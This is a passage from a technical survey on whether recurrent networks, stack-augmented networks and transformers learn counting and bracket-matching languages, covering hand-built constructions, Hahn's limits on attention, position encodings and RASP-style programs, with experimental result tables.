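This construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might not find anything like them. Hewitt and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs of this size, with 2 to 128 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 3 or 5. They tested the networks on strings up to twice as long as those in training and measured the probability the networks assigned to the correct closing bracket, averaged over the distances to its opening bracket. With 20 million symbols of training data, the error was below 0.0001 in every setting.

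These LSTMs cannot have relied on a table of stacks. With 128 types and a depth of 5, there are about 34 billion full stacks, and 20 million training symbols could cover less than 0.1% of them. The networks must have handled new combinations of brackets using what they had learned about the parts. The scores alone don't show whether they used slots like those in the construction.

Sennhauser and Berwick found that LSTMs used memory much less efficiently. The number of hidden units needed to keep errors below 5% grew exponentially with depth, whereas under the construction, 50 units would be enough for two types of bracket and a depth of 25. The two studies are compatible because Hewitt and colleagues tested longer strings but never deeper ones. LSTMs learned to handle new stacks within a small, familiar range of depths, but failed at depths they had not seen in training.

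### A stack of symbols with lengths

A separate stack removes the depth limit, but an ordinary stack doesn't work with gradient descent. The network either pushes a symbol or doesn't, so a small change in the weights usually has no effect and occasionally has a large one. In the early 1990s, Giles, Sun, Das and others developed the neural network pushdown automaton, which avoids this by letting the network push or pop part of a symbol.

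At each step, a recurrent network receives the input symbol and the top of the stack, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. A positive number pushes the input symbol with that length, and a negative one removes that much length from the top. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the stack contains, from bottom to top, a (length 0.32), a (0.2), b (0.7) and a (0.4). The network always reads the top 1.0 of the stack, which here consists of 0.4 of a and 0.6 of b. An output of −0.86 removes the top a and 0.46 of the b. The stack is then only 0.76 long, so the network reads all of it, 0.52 of a and 0.24 of b.

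Reading a fixed length makes the reading change gradually with the size of the pop. If the network read only the top symbol, a pop of 0.9 could remove exactly all of an *a* and expose the *b* below it, while a pop of 0.899 would leave 0.001 of the *a* on top, and the network would read *a* instead of *b*. With a fixed length, the two readings differ by only 0.001 of a symbol.

For most tasks, the network learned only from whether each complete string was correct. For a correct string, it had to end with an empty stack and a particular output. After training on 50 short strings of one bracket type, it correctly classified every string of up to 20 symbols, but small errors in the lengths caused mistakes on longer ones. Sun and colleagues then rounded each action to a full push, a full pop or nothing, and rounded the network's internal state to a few fixed values. This produced an ordinary machine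 with a stack, which correctly classified the longer strings the original network had got wrong.

One type of bracket doesn't test the order of the stack, and Sun and colleagues note that the stack in this case is "in fact only a counter". Their harder task used palindromes with a marker in the middle, such as abbcbba, so the network had to compare each symbol in the second half with the one it had stored. The usual versions of the network failed to learn this, even with hints. It succeeded after the researchers added more connections for controlling the stack and a training signal that showed when a string could no longer be correct.

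The trained network misclassified only four of the 29,523 strings of up to nine symbols. One was ababcbaba, which it should have accepted. It pushed the first four symbols almost completely, but its pops were a little too small. By the last symbol, the top of the stack was a mixture of 0.65 of a and 0.35 of b, so the network popped only 0.28. The stack ended with a length of 1.08 instead of 0, and the network rejected the string. After rounding, the machine classified all 21.5 million strings of up to 15 symbols correctly, but only if it stopped reading as soon as it detected a mismatch. Otherwise, some incorrect strings could still end in an accepting state.

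### Averaging a push and a pop

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, used a simpler method. Their Stack-RNN stores a number in each position of the stack. At every step, the network chooses a weight p for pushing and a weight q for popping, which add up to 1. It computes what the stack would look like after each operation and takes the weighted average. If v is the new value and position 0 is the top, the update is

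sₜ[0] = p·v + q·sₜ₋₁[1]

sₜ[i] = p·sₜ₋₁[i−1] + q·sₜ₋₁[i+1] for every lower position i

Suppose the stack holds 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, with −1 marking the empty positions below. The network produces the new value 0.5, with a weight of 0.8 on pushing and 0.2 on popping.

| Position | Before | After a full push | After a full pop | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
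| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.04 |
| Fourth | −1 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.28 |

Raising the push weight from 0.8 to 0.81 would change the top value from 0.44 to 0.443. Gradient descent can therefore use the effect of a slightly stronger push to move towards a full one. But partial operations blur the stack's contents. If the intended operation has a weight of 0.99 at every step, after 100 steps only 37% of the contents come from the intended sequence of operations. Joulin and Mikolov reduced this problem by rounding the weights during testing.

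Their networks had 40 hidden units and ten stacks. They removed the usual connections between successive hidden states, so the stacks had to hold all the memory. After training on counting languages with n below 20, the networks were correct up to n = 60 on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ and aⁿb²ⁿ. On aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, rounding raised the score from 43% to 100%. The networks also learned to repeat a sequence of two symbols in reverse, which requires remembering order as well as counting. LSTMs did not seem to generalize on this task. Training on the harder tasks often took several attempts from different starting weights.

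Suzgun and colleagues tested stacks of this kind on Dyck languages with two, three and six types of bracket, using the same string lengths and strict scoring as in their counting experiments. They compared an ordinary LSTM with the 2015 Stack-RNN, a slightly modified version of it, an LSTM with a stack, and a "Baby-NTM". The Baby-NTM has a fixed row of 104 memory cells, which it can shift or rotate in either direction. The table gives the percentage of test strings that each model got completely right, as a median over ten runs with the average in parentheses.

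| Network | Dyck-2 | Dyck-3 | Dyck-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.0 (1.4) | 0.02 (0.04) | 0 (0.01) |
| Stack-RNN, 2015 version | 100 (70.0) | 91.3 (66.7) | 99.99 (99.7) |
| Stack-RNN, 2019 version | 100 (99.99) | 100 (80.0) | 99.99 (99.85) |
| LSTM with a stack | 98.3 (87.5) | 61.5 (55.5) | 99.2 (98.2) |
| Baby-NTM | 99.9 (68.7) | 23.4 (44.5) | 99.97 (99.87) |

The scores for six types are higher than those for three because the networks used for six had more memory. In the first two columns, each stack position held one number and the networks had eight hidden units. With this setup, no network got more than about 60% on six types. Suzgun and colleagues then used five numbers per position and 12 hidden units, which gave the results in the last column.

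### What a built-in stack leaves to learn

The designer of these networks supplies the most important part of the algorithm, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. As Wiles and colleagues point out, the network itself then only has to act as a finite-state machine. It still has to learn when to push and pop, how to represent each type of bracket, and how to recognize an empty stack.

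A Baby-NTM can learn a method that nobody specified. Suzgun and colleagues found that one network trained on Dyck-2 rotated its memory for a round opening bracket and shifted it for a square one. Both operations make room at the top when the last cell is empty, so both work as a push. The network also kept a value of about 0.45 at the bottom, which allowed it to detect when every bracket had closed.

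Training doesn't always find a method like this. Two of the ten runs of the best Stack-RNN failed on Dyck-3. On palindromes whose two halves used the same letters, only 3 of 90 runs succeeded when each position held one number. Using five numbers per position solved the problem. Suzgun and colleagues also report that earlier stack networks by Hao and colleagues were harder to train than LSTMs and did not fully learn to use the stack on Dyck-2.

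The comparison with the ordinary LSTM also exaggerates the benefit of a stack, because the stack adds memory as well as a way to organize it. The LSTM for Dyck-2 had only eight hidden units, which is enough for a depth of 4 in the construction by Hewitt and colleagues, but strings of 52 to 100 symbols can nest much deeper. A fairer comparison would give the LSTM as much memory as the stack network. More units alone may not be enough, since Sennhauser and Berwick trained LSTMs with up to 50 units, and these still failed at depths left out of training.

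A network with a stack may not use it as a stack if the task doesn't require it. Joulin and Mikolov also trained their network to predict the next word in English newspaper text, where clauses nest but rarely deeply. Its perplexity was 118, better than a simple recurrent network's 129 but slightly worse than the LSTM's 115. They observed that the network had learned to use its stacks to keep a gradually fading record of which words had appeared recently, without their order.

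## The first transformers trained on counting and brackets

By 2020, transformers had replaced recurrent networks in much of language processing, and researchers began to ask whether they could count. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer carries no state from symbol to symbol, so it must use attention to compute the nesting depth from scratch at each position.

### Counting with an average

In attention, each position computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. To update position i, the network compares its query with the key of every visible position j, which gives a score sⱼ. It then turns the scores into weights and averages the values vⱼ:

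αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (sum of exp(s) over all visible positions)

output = sum of αⱼvⱼ

The attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output is an average, not a total. If every key is zero, all the scores are equal and each of the i visible positions gets a weight of 1/i, which is called uniform attention.

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, built a counter from attention that averages the values at all positions so far. Each opening bracket has the value +1 and each closing bracket −1, so the output at position i is the depth divided by i. One such layer is enough for next-symbol prediction, because a closing bracket is legal when the depth is above zero, and dividing by i doesn't change the sign. A shuffle of several Dyck-1 languages needs one average for each type of bracket.

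To accept or reject a string, the network must also check that the depth never fell below zero. From the first layer's average, it can compute an error at each position, which is zero if the average is zero or more and otherwise equals the average's absolute value. A second layer averages these errors, which can't cancel out because none are negative. In the string "())(", for example, the first layer's average is zero at the last position but negative at the third, so the second layer's final average is above zero and the string is rejected.

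| Position | Symbol | Running sum | First average | Error | Second average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ) | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 4 | ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |

At the last position, the first average is 0 because the string has two brackets of each kind. The second average is 1/12. A balanced string gives 0 for both, so the network should reject this one.

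In *An Algebra of Transformers*, Wang, Wang and Kang (2026) formally prove that a hand-built two-layer transformer of this kind is correct for every non-empty string. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and that an outside observer makes the final comparison with zero, so it covers the method but not any trained network. The design comes from *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions. The *Cookbook* also cites a proof that a single layer of fixed size can't recognize Dyck languages at every length.

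The comparison with zero is the weak point because the difference to be detected shrinks as the string gets longer. At position n, a depth of 1 gives an average of 1/n and a depth of 0 gives 0, so the difference is 0.1 at position 10 but only 0.001 at position 1,000. The second layer's average can be even smaller. If the depth falls to −1 just before the last symbol and then returns to 0, that average is 1/(n(n − 1)), or about one millionth for a string of 1,000 symbols.

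The main difficulty is turning such small differences into a clear decision, rather than storing them. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that r bits of precision are enough for lengths that grow exponentially with r. But suppose the network trains on Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 symbols. The smallest positive average in training is 1/49, and a threshold halfway between that and zero, at 1/98, classifies every training string correctly. At position 99, a depth of 1 gives an average of 1/99, which is below the threshold, so the network treats an open bracket as closed. An LSTM's counter doesn't have this problem, because an open bracket adds the same amount to the cell wherever it occurs.

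### What Hahn proved, and for which kind of attention

The difficulty with 1/n is one case of a more general limit. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved the first theorems about what transformers cannot do, using Dyck-2 and parity as test languages. Parity is the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s, and a finite-state machine with two states can recognize it.

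Hahn's strongest result is about hard attention, a simplified version in which each position reads only the position with the highest score. He showed that fixing a small share of the symbols, say 10%, can draw so much of the network's attention to them that its output depends on only a bounded number of the others, however long the string is. Such a network therefore can't compute parity on long strings, because changing any ignored symbol changes the correct answer but not the output. The same argument rules out Dyck-1, and therefore Dyck-2.

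Hard attention can still recognize aⁿbⁿ if each position encodes its place in the string. One attention head (a separate attention calculation within a layer) finds the length, and another looks for a b in the first half or an a in the second. A single misplaced symbol is enough to reject the string, so the network doesn't need to count. But hard attention reads one position at a time, so it can't compute an average as uniform attention does. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to uniform attention, and this is why the two-layer construction can recognize a language that the theorem seems to rule out.

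Hahn proved a weaker limit for ordinary attention, which he calls soft attention. In a string of length n, changing one symbol other than the last changes the final activations by at most a constant divided by n. In Dyck-2, changing the type of one open bracket can change which closing bracket must come next. On a long string, the network's outputs for the two cases are almost the same, so it can't give the correct bracket a high probability in both. As n grows, its loss on parity approaches that of guessing, and its loss on Dyck-2 stays above the best possible value by at least a fixed amount.

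This is a limit on confidence rather than accuracy. Suppose the network's score for the correct closing bracket exceeds its score for the wrong one by 500/n, where n is the input length. The network then gives the correct bracket a probability of 0.99995 at n = 50, 0.73 at n = 500 and 0.52 at n = 5,000. It still ranks the correct bracket first at every length, but its loss on this decision approaches one bit, the same as guessing at random between the two brackets. Hahn explains that proving a comparable limit on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

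The constant also depends on the network's weights, number of layers and number of heads. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, someone can build a transformer that makes no errors up to that length. The theorem implies only that the network or its weights must get larger as the maximum rises, so it predicts little about strings of 100 symbols.

Later work also narrowed the theorem's scope. The limit for soft attention assumes that no step of the calculation can magnify small differences without bound, but most transformers include layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. This operation turns the pair (1/n, −1/n) into (1, −1) for every n. *The Transformer Cookbook* describes this as a way around Hahn's limit. In practice, it only postpones the problem to larger n, because software adds a small constant before dividing,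 to avoid dividing by zero. If 0.00001 is added to the variance, the first number in the normalized pair is 0.95 at n = 100, 0.30 at n = 1,000 and 0.03 at n = 10,000.

### Small transformers on counting languages

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on 27 languages, using the same prediction task and strict scoring as Suzgun and colleagues. The networks were small, with at most four layers and 32 numbers per position. For most languages, they trained on 10,000 strings.

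They also varied how the network represented the order of the symbols. The usual method adds a position encoding, a list of numbers that identifies each place in the string. Some of their transformers had no encoding and relied only on the mask, which hides later symbols. The table gives the percentage of strings predicted correctly in the test group with the longest strings.

| Language | Longest in training | Longest in test | Transformer, mask only | Transformer, absolute encoding | LSTM |
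|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 50 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shuffle of two | 50 | 150 | 93.0 | 63.3 | 100 |
| Shuffle of four | 100 | 200 | 98.8 | 20.8 | 99.6 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 150 | 450 | 100 | 5.3 | 97.8 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 200 | 600 | 99.4 | 0 | 99.9 |

Each figure is the average of the five best results from a search over about 162 configurations for the transformers and 40 for the LSTMs, so it reflects well-chosen networks rather than typical ones. Transformers without positional encodings did about as well as LSTMs. Those with encodings usually handled strings of the training lengths but failed on longer ones, probably because the longer strings contained positions whose encodings had not appeared in training.

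The trained networks appeared to use the averaging method. In a network trained on the shuffle of two bracket types, the attention weights were nearly uniform, and the values of opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. The attention output correlated at 0.99 with depth divided by position, and different numbers in the output tracked different bracket types. This is stronger evidence than the scores, although a correlation doesn't show that the network's predictions depend on that ratio.

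*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) tested that dependence. It followed *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, which had trained simple classifiers to read the depth of each bracket type from a transformer's hidden activations. When Singh removed the main direction that such a classifier used, the share of strings predicted entirely correctly fell to almost zero. Removing random directions had no effect. He changed only the final activations, just before the output, so the experiment shows that the output uses depth but doesn't show how the earlier parts of the model compute it. The classifiers recover a set of counts rather than the stack mentioned in the titles, since the shuffle languages don't need a stack.

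Averaging over the whole string also makes it hard for a transformer to forget earlier symbols. Bhattamishra and colleagues added a reset symbol to Dyck-1 that required the network to ignore everything before it. Transformers with one layer got at most 56% of strings right, even at training lengths. Those with two layers got 100% right at training lengths and more than 99% on longer strings. An LSTM can reset its counter by closing its forget gate.

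### The missing depth and the start symbol

Some regular languages, which need no counter at all, turned out to be harder for the transformers than Dyck-1.

| Language | Training lengths | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 68.7 | 0 |
| An even number of a's | 100 | 0 |
| Dyck-1, depth at most 2 | 74.6 | 3.1 |
| Dyck-1, depth at most 12 | 95.8 | 1.5 |

These percentages are for transformers with position encodings; LSTMs scored 100% throughout. The transformers scored perfectly on even numbers of a's at training lengths by memorizing the encodings. Their score fell to 1.3% when Bhattamishra and colleagues removed the connections that carry a position's own contents past the attention step. With an encoding that alternates between two values, transformers solved this task at every tested length, but they failed when the number of a's had to be a multiple of four.

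Limiting the depth makes the language simpler for a finite-state machine but can make it harder for a transformer. The network must now predict that an opening bracket is illegal once the depth reaches its limit, and it can't get the depth from the average, which is 1 after "(", "((" and "(((". This doesn't matter in ordinary Dyck-1, where the network only has to know whether the depth is above zero. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a transformer with only a mask gives the same output at every position of a string made of one repeated symbol, so it can't recognize parity or Dyck-1 with a depth limit of two or more.

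That conclusion no longer holds for bounded depth if every string begins with a start symbol. Suppose the network keeps a second average, in which the start symbol counts as 1 and every bracket as 0. After n brackets, the first average is depth/(n + 1) and the second is 1/(n + 1), so dividing the first by the second gives the depth. After "(" the averages are 1/2 and 1/2, which gives a depth of 1, and after "((" they are 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 2. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) uses this idea to prove that two layers of uniform attention, with a mask and a start symbol but no position encodings, can generate bracket strings of any length. The network in the proof grows with the number of bracket types and the maximum depth.

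A start symbol had already made a large difference in experiments. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer transformers on 32,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, with one to four types of bracket. Their networks had about 1.6 million weights, many more than those of Bhattamishra and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of strings of 102 to 126 symbols on which every prediction was correct.

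| Network | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 | Dyck-3 | Dyck-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no start symbol | 98.9 | almost 0 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Transformer, start symbol | 100 | 58.8 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, no start symbol | 99.6 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 60.2 |

The start symbol made little difference to the transformer on Dyck-1, where the sign of the average is enough, but it helped greatly on languages with more types of bracket. The LSTM's scores on those languages fell slightly when it had a start symbol. On strings of 76 to 100 symbols, the transformer with a start symbol scored about 93% on each of the three harder languages, compared with 79% to 88% for the LSTM. The transformer's accuracy fell on more deeply nested strings, from about 94% at depth 10 to 72% at depth 20 on Dyck-2.

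Ebrahimi and colleagues then looked at the attention weights in the second layer. In the transformer with a start symbol, each closing bracket gave nearly all its weight to the latest opening bracket still unmatched. After "([]", for instance, the last position attended to "(", which determines the next legal closing bracket. When no bracket was left open, the closing bracket attended to the start symbol, which marked an empty stack.

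They counted an attention pattern as compatible with a stack if, for every closing bracket that left another bracket open, at least one head gave its highest weight to the right place. With the start symbol, every pattern at the training lengths passed this test. Without it, almost none passed for Dyck-2, even on strings of 40 to 50 symbols, where the network's predictions were nearly perfect. That network evidently used another method, which worked only at the training lengths.

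### Finding the top of the stack by its depth

The attention pattern doesn't show how the second layer can locate the right bracket without a stack. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) gave an explanation for Dyck-(k,D), which has k types of bracket and a maximum depth of D.

The top of the stack is always the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. In "([]", the depths after each bracket are 1, 2 and 1. The current depth is 1, and the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")". A transformer can therefore find the top of the stack by searching for the latest opening bracket at the current depth, without storing a list of open brackets.

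Yao and colleagues do this with two layers. The first uses uniform attention to compute depth divided by position. Layer normalization and the small network after attention then turn this into a pair of numbers that represents the depth as an angle:

(cos θ, sin θ), where θ = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d))

Multiplying two such pairs entry by entry and adding the products gives exactly 1 if the depths are equal, and less than 1 otherwise. Attention scores use the same operation, so the second layer can search for a matching depth. It scores position j by

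20D² × (match between the depths) + j/n + 2 × (1 for an opening bracket, 0 for a closing one)

The first term is large enough to rule out every candidate at the wrong depth, the last term rules out closing brackets, and j/n gives the latest remaining candidate the highest score.

Their other construction uses hard attention and D + 1 layers. In each of the first D layers, every unmatched bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side, and neighbouring pairs of the same type cancel. On "([])", the first layer cancels the square brackets and the second cancels the round ones. The last layer checks that no unmatched brackets remain. This is consistent with Hahn's theorem, which applies to unlimited depth, where no fixed number of layers would be enough.

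The two-layer network needs only about log₂k numbers at each position, whatever the maximum depth D, whereas a recurrent network's memory has to grow with D. Yao and colleagues call this a memory advantage, but the transformer's total memory grows with n because it keeps the contents of all n positions. It searches them again at every step, so its running time grows with n². It also needs precision that grows with log n.

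To see whether training could produce such networks, they trained on strings of up to 700 symbols, with eight types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10, and tested on strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols. Transformers with at least two layers were almost perfect at the training lengths with any of three position encodings. On longer strings, the only encoding that still worked was a single number, the position divided by 6,000. The two standard encodings, one learned and one made of sine and cosine waves, failed. Bhattamishra and colleagues' poor results with position encodings were therefore partly due to the encodings they chose.

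Yao and colleagues also compared two-layer transformers with LSTMs. The transformer scored above 95% on the longer strings with 30 numbers per position, while the LSTM needed 50 units. Across 16 combinations of bracket types and depth, with up to 128 types and a depth of up to 15, the transformers scored above 94% on longer strings. The LSTMs fell below 80% on the three largest combinations, but they had at most 50 units, and the construction by Hewitt and colleagues would use 300 for the largest.

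These scores are averages over closing brackets, a much easier standard than getting every prediction in a string right. They also leave out the task on which the smaller transformers had failed, predicting that an opening bracket is illegal at the maximum depth. The test strings were longer than the training strings but no deeper. Yao and colleagues say their two-layer construction can be extended to unlimited depth if the network also receives the length of the string, but they doubt that training would find it. They similarly attribute the weaker attention patterns that Ebrahimi and colleagues saw on deep strings to the difficulty of learning the encoding of depth and extending it beyond familiar depths.

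Bhattamishra and colleagues had suggested, based on their results, that transformers generalize on the simplest regular languages, those of dot-depth 1, but not on more complex ones. Dot-depth measures how many levels of nested concatenation a language's definition needs, and Dyck-1 with a maximum depth of m has dot-depth m. Yao and colleagues' transformers succeeded at depths up to 15, but this is only weak evidence against the suggested limit because the scoring was easier. The proof that uses a start symbol is stronger evidence that the architecture itself does not impose this limit. Later theories instead predict length generalization from the operations a task requires.

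## Which counting tasks transformers carry over to longer inputs

Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers counted brackets in strings three times as long as any in training but failed at parity. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks parity as the simpler task, because a machine with only two states can compute it. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) tested how well the hierarchy predicts length generalization, using 20,910 networks and 15 tasks.

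### A ranking built for step-by-step machines

In each task, the network received one string and had to produce another, such as the same string reversed. Delétang and colleagues assigned each task to the level of the simplest machine that can do it. They trained the networks on inputs of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on 41 to 500. A network's score was the percentage of output symbols it got right on the longer inputs in the best of ten runs. They counted a score of at least 90% as success.

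Besides the simple recurrent network and the LSTM, they trained a recurrent network with a stack and one with a tape of memory cells like the Baby-NTM's. For the transformer, they tried five ways of handling position and reported the best result. Guessing scores 20% on the two arithmetic tasks and on sorting, and 50% on the others.

| Task | Level | Simple recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
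|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Arithmetic without brackets | regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 |
| Reversing a string | context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Arithmetic with brackets | context-free | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 |
| Duplicating a string | context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Sorting | context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

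The simple recurrent network and its two extensions mostly follow the hierarchy, each succeeding on tasks up to the level its memory supports. The transformer fails on tasks near the bottom but succeeds at sorting, which is two levels up. Sorting here uses only five symbols, so a network can produce the output by counting how often each one appears. If the input has three 1s and two 2s, the output starts 1 1 1 2 2, whatever order they came in. The LSTM sorts well for the same reason.

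Delétang and colleagues conclude that neither the LSTM nor the transformer fits the Chomsky hierarchy well. Counters are enough to recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ but not Dyck-2, even though the hierarchy places aⁿbⁿcⁿ at a higher level. The transformer fits worse than the LSTM because the hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory of a machine that updates its state at every symbol. A transformer keeps all the symbols but has no such state, and it can perform only as many successive steps as it has layers.

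### Positions that training never reached

Delétang and colleagues suspected that position encodings caused many of the transformer's failures. A learned encoding gives each position its own list of numbers, and gradient descent adjusts that list only when a training string reaches the position. If no training string has more than 40 symbols, the list for position 41 keeps its random starting values. When the network is given a longer string, its later layers receive numbers unlike any they were trained on.

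Encodings made of sine and cosine waves have a formula for every position, but longer inputs can still produce values that were absent from training. For example, sin(p/100) rises from 0.01 to 0.39 over positions 1 to 40 and reaches −1 at position 471. If a network was trained only on the first 40 positions, its training included no negative values from that wave. Encodings of the distance between two positions have a similar problem, because longer strings contain longer distances. Delétang and colleagues plotted the transformer's first-layer activations on string reversal. The activations for inputs of 50 symbols looked much like those for inputs of 40, but those for inputs of 150 fell in a completely different region.

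One remedy is to number the positions in each training string from a random starting value, so that a string of 40 symbols might occupy positions 312 to 351. Training then covers every position without using longer strings.

### Counting past the largest number in training

Chang and Bisk's *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) used this remedy to separate unseen positions from unseen counts. The networks read a string of a's and had to output the running count after each one. Training strings had at most 50 a's, and test strings had 51 to 100.

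A network that has never produced the symbol 73 also can't be expected to produce it at the 73rd a. Transformers whose training data also included the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, 100 learned to recite it but still scored 0% on longer runs. Chang and Bisk therefore put a starting number before each run, so that the correct answer after "10 a a a" is 13. The training answers then went up to 100, although no run had more than 50 a's.

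The second task was counting modulo 10, where the answer returns to 0 after 9. The third was selective counting, in which strings mix up to ten kinds of symbol and the network must output how many times the current symbol has occurred. These counts never exceeded 10, so only the string length was new. The fourth task was selective counting modulo 4.

The table shows accuracy on inputs longer than those used in training. Each figure is for the best of five runs, with the best number of layers (one, two or four) and at the best point in training.

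| Network | Starting number | Modulo 10 | Selective | Selective, modulo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no encoding | 46.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 91.8 |
| Transformer, sine waves | 78.7 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 |
| Transformer, learned | 51.9 | 100 | 100 | 97.3 |
| Transformer, rotary | 98.9 | 11.8 | 52.5 | 39.8 |
| Transformer, single number | 83.8 | 12.1 | 98.2 | 54.6 |
| Simple recurrent | 100 | 100 | 95.1 | 100 |
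| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S4 | 100 | 100 | 72.9 | 37.8 |
| Mamba | 99.9 | 16.6 | 99.8 | 60.7 |
| RWKV | 93.8 | 12.8 | 100 | 83.1 |

No position encoding worked for every task. The rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so it affects the attention weights but not the values being averaged. On a run of identical a's, a transformer with this encoding therefore gives the same output at every position, as does one with no encoding. Neither could fit even the training sequences for counting modulo 10 until Chang and Bisk added a start symbol.

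Transformers with learned or sine-wave position encodings did well on this task, but Chang and Bisk's analysis suggests that they measured distance instead of counting symbols. They appear to have subtracted the first position from the current one, modulo 10, which gives the right answer only because every symbol is an a.

On the task with a starting number, only the rotary encoding came close to a perfect score. But the same four-layer design failed when Chang and Bisk made the test runs four times as long as the training runs. Counts larger than any in training remained difficult even when training covered every position and every answer.

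### Newer recurrent networks

S4 and Mamba are state-space models, recurrent networks that drop the squashing function from the update:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

Without a nonlinear function between states, the third state can be written out as A²Bx₁ + ABx₂ + Bx₃, and a computer can calculate all the terms at once instead of waiting for each earlier state. This makes training much faster on modern hardware. RWKV gets the same speedup by keeping a sum in which older contributions shrink over time.

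Chang and Bisk suspect that the newer networks lose some ability to count because of this simpler update. The results for counting modulo 10 support this, since S4 scored 100% while RWKV and Mamba stayed close to guessing. A linear update can count in a cycle by rotating the state 36 degrees for each a, so that ten a's complete a full turn. The matrix in S4 can do this. RWKV multiplies the old state by a number between 0 and 1, as Mamba usually does, which can shrink the state but not rotate it.

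Ordinary counting requires A to equal exactly 1, as in the linear bracket counter. Runs of 100 symbols are too short to reveal slow drift.

### Short programs as a guide

If the Chomsky hierarchy is the wrong ranking for transformers, a better one might be based on operations that transformers can perform. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced a programming language made of such operations, RASP, in 2021. A RASP program has no loops, and each line either transforms every position separately or moves information between positions as attention does.

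Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, defined a restricted version called RASP-L. It leaves out operations that a transformer could in principle perform but would struggle to learn, such as halving a position number. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize in length under three conditions:

- a single transformer can solve the task at every length
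- the solution has a short RASP-L program
- the training data rule out every shorter program that would fail on longer inputs

Zhou and colleagues suggest that training a transformer tends to find the shortest program that fits the data, even without an objective that rewards short programs. Lan and colleagues also favoured short descriptions, but they imposed that preference through their minimum description length objective.

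They tested seven tasks. Transformers generalized to longer inputs on the four with short programs: finding the most common symbol, sorting, copying a string with no repeated symbols, and listing the numbers between two given ones, which they call counting although it involves no totals. Transformers trained to list up to 50 numbers could list 100 almost perfectly. When all the training lists had the same length, the models didn't generalize at all, as the third condition predicts.

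Zhou and colleagues found no short programs for parity, addition, or copying strings with repeated symbols. Transformers failed on all three. On parity and addition, they did no better than chance when inputs were only five symbols longer than those in training.

The conjecture also suggested how to make a hard task easier. A transformer can solve parity with a simple step-by-step method if it writes down each intermediate result. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to write the running parity after each 1, along with a label showing where that 1 was. Most runs trained on strings of more than 35 symbols then solved strings of 50. But for finding the most common symbol, which already has a short program, adding intermediate steps that needed a longer program made generalization worse.

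The researchers changed the task and correctly predicted the effect, which is better evidence than sorting tasks into groups after seeing the results. But nobody has defined exactly how short a program must be, and failing to find a short one doesn't prove that none exists.

### C-RASP and its program for Dyck-1

C-RASP makes the idea precise enough for proofs. A C-RASP program can test which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions (including the current one) where some condition holds, compare sums of such counts, and combine the answers with "and", "or" and "not". The program for Dyck-1 has five lines, which apply at every position:

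1. opens = number of "(" so far
2. closes = number of ")" so far
3. below = true if closes is greater than opens
4. faults = number of positions so far where below is true
5. accept = true if faults is 0 and opens equals closes

On the string "(()))(" the program gives these values:

| Position | Symbol | opens | closes | below | faults | accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | false | 0 | false |
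| 2 | ( | 2 | 0 | false | 0 | false |
| 3 | ) | 2 | 1 | false | 0 | false |
| 4 | ) | 2 | 2 | false | 0 | true |
| 5 | ) | 2 | 3 | true | 1 | false |
| 6 | ( | 3 | 3 | false | 1 | false |

The program accepts the first four symbols, "(())", which are balanced. The totals are equal again at the end, but the program still rejects the string because of the fault at position 5.

*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) showed how to translate any C-RASP program into the weights of a transformer that has a start symbol and counts by uniform attention.

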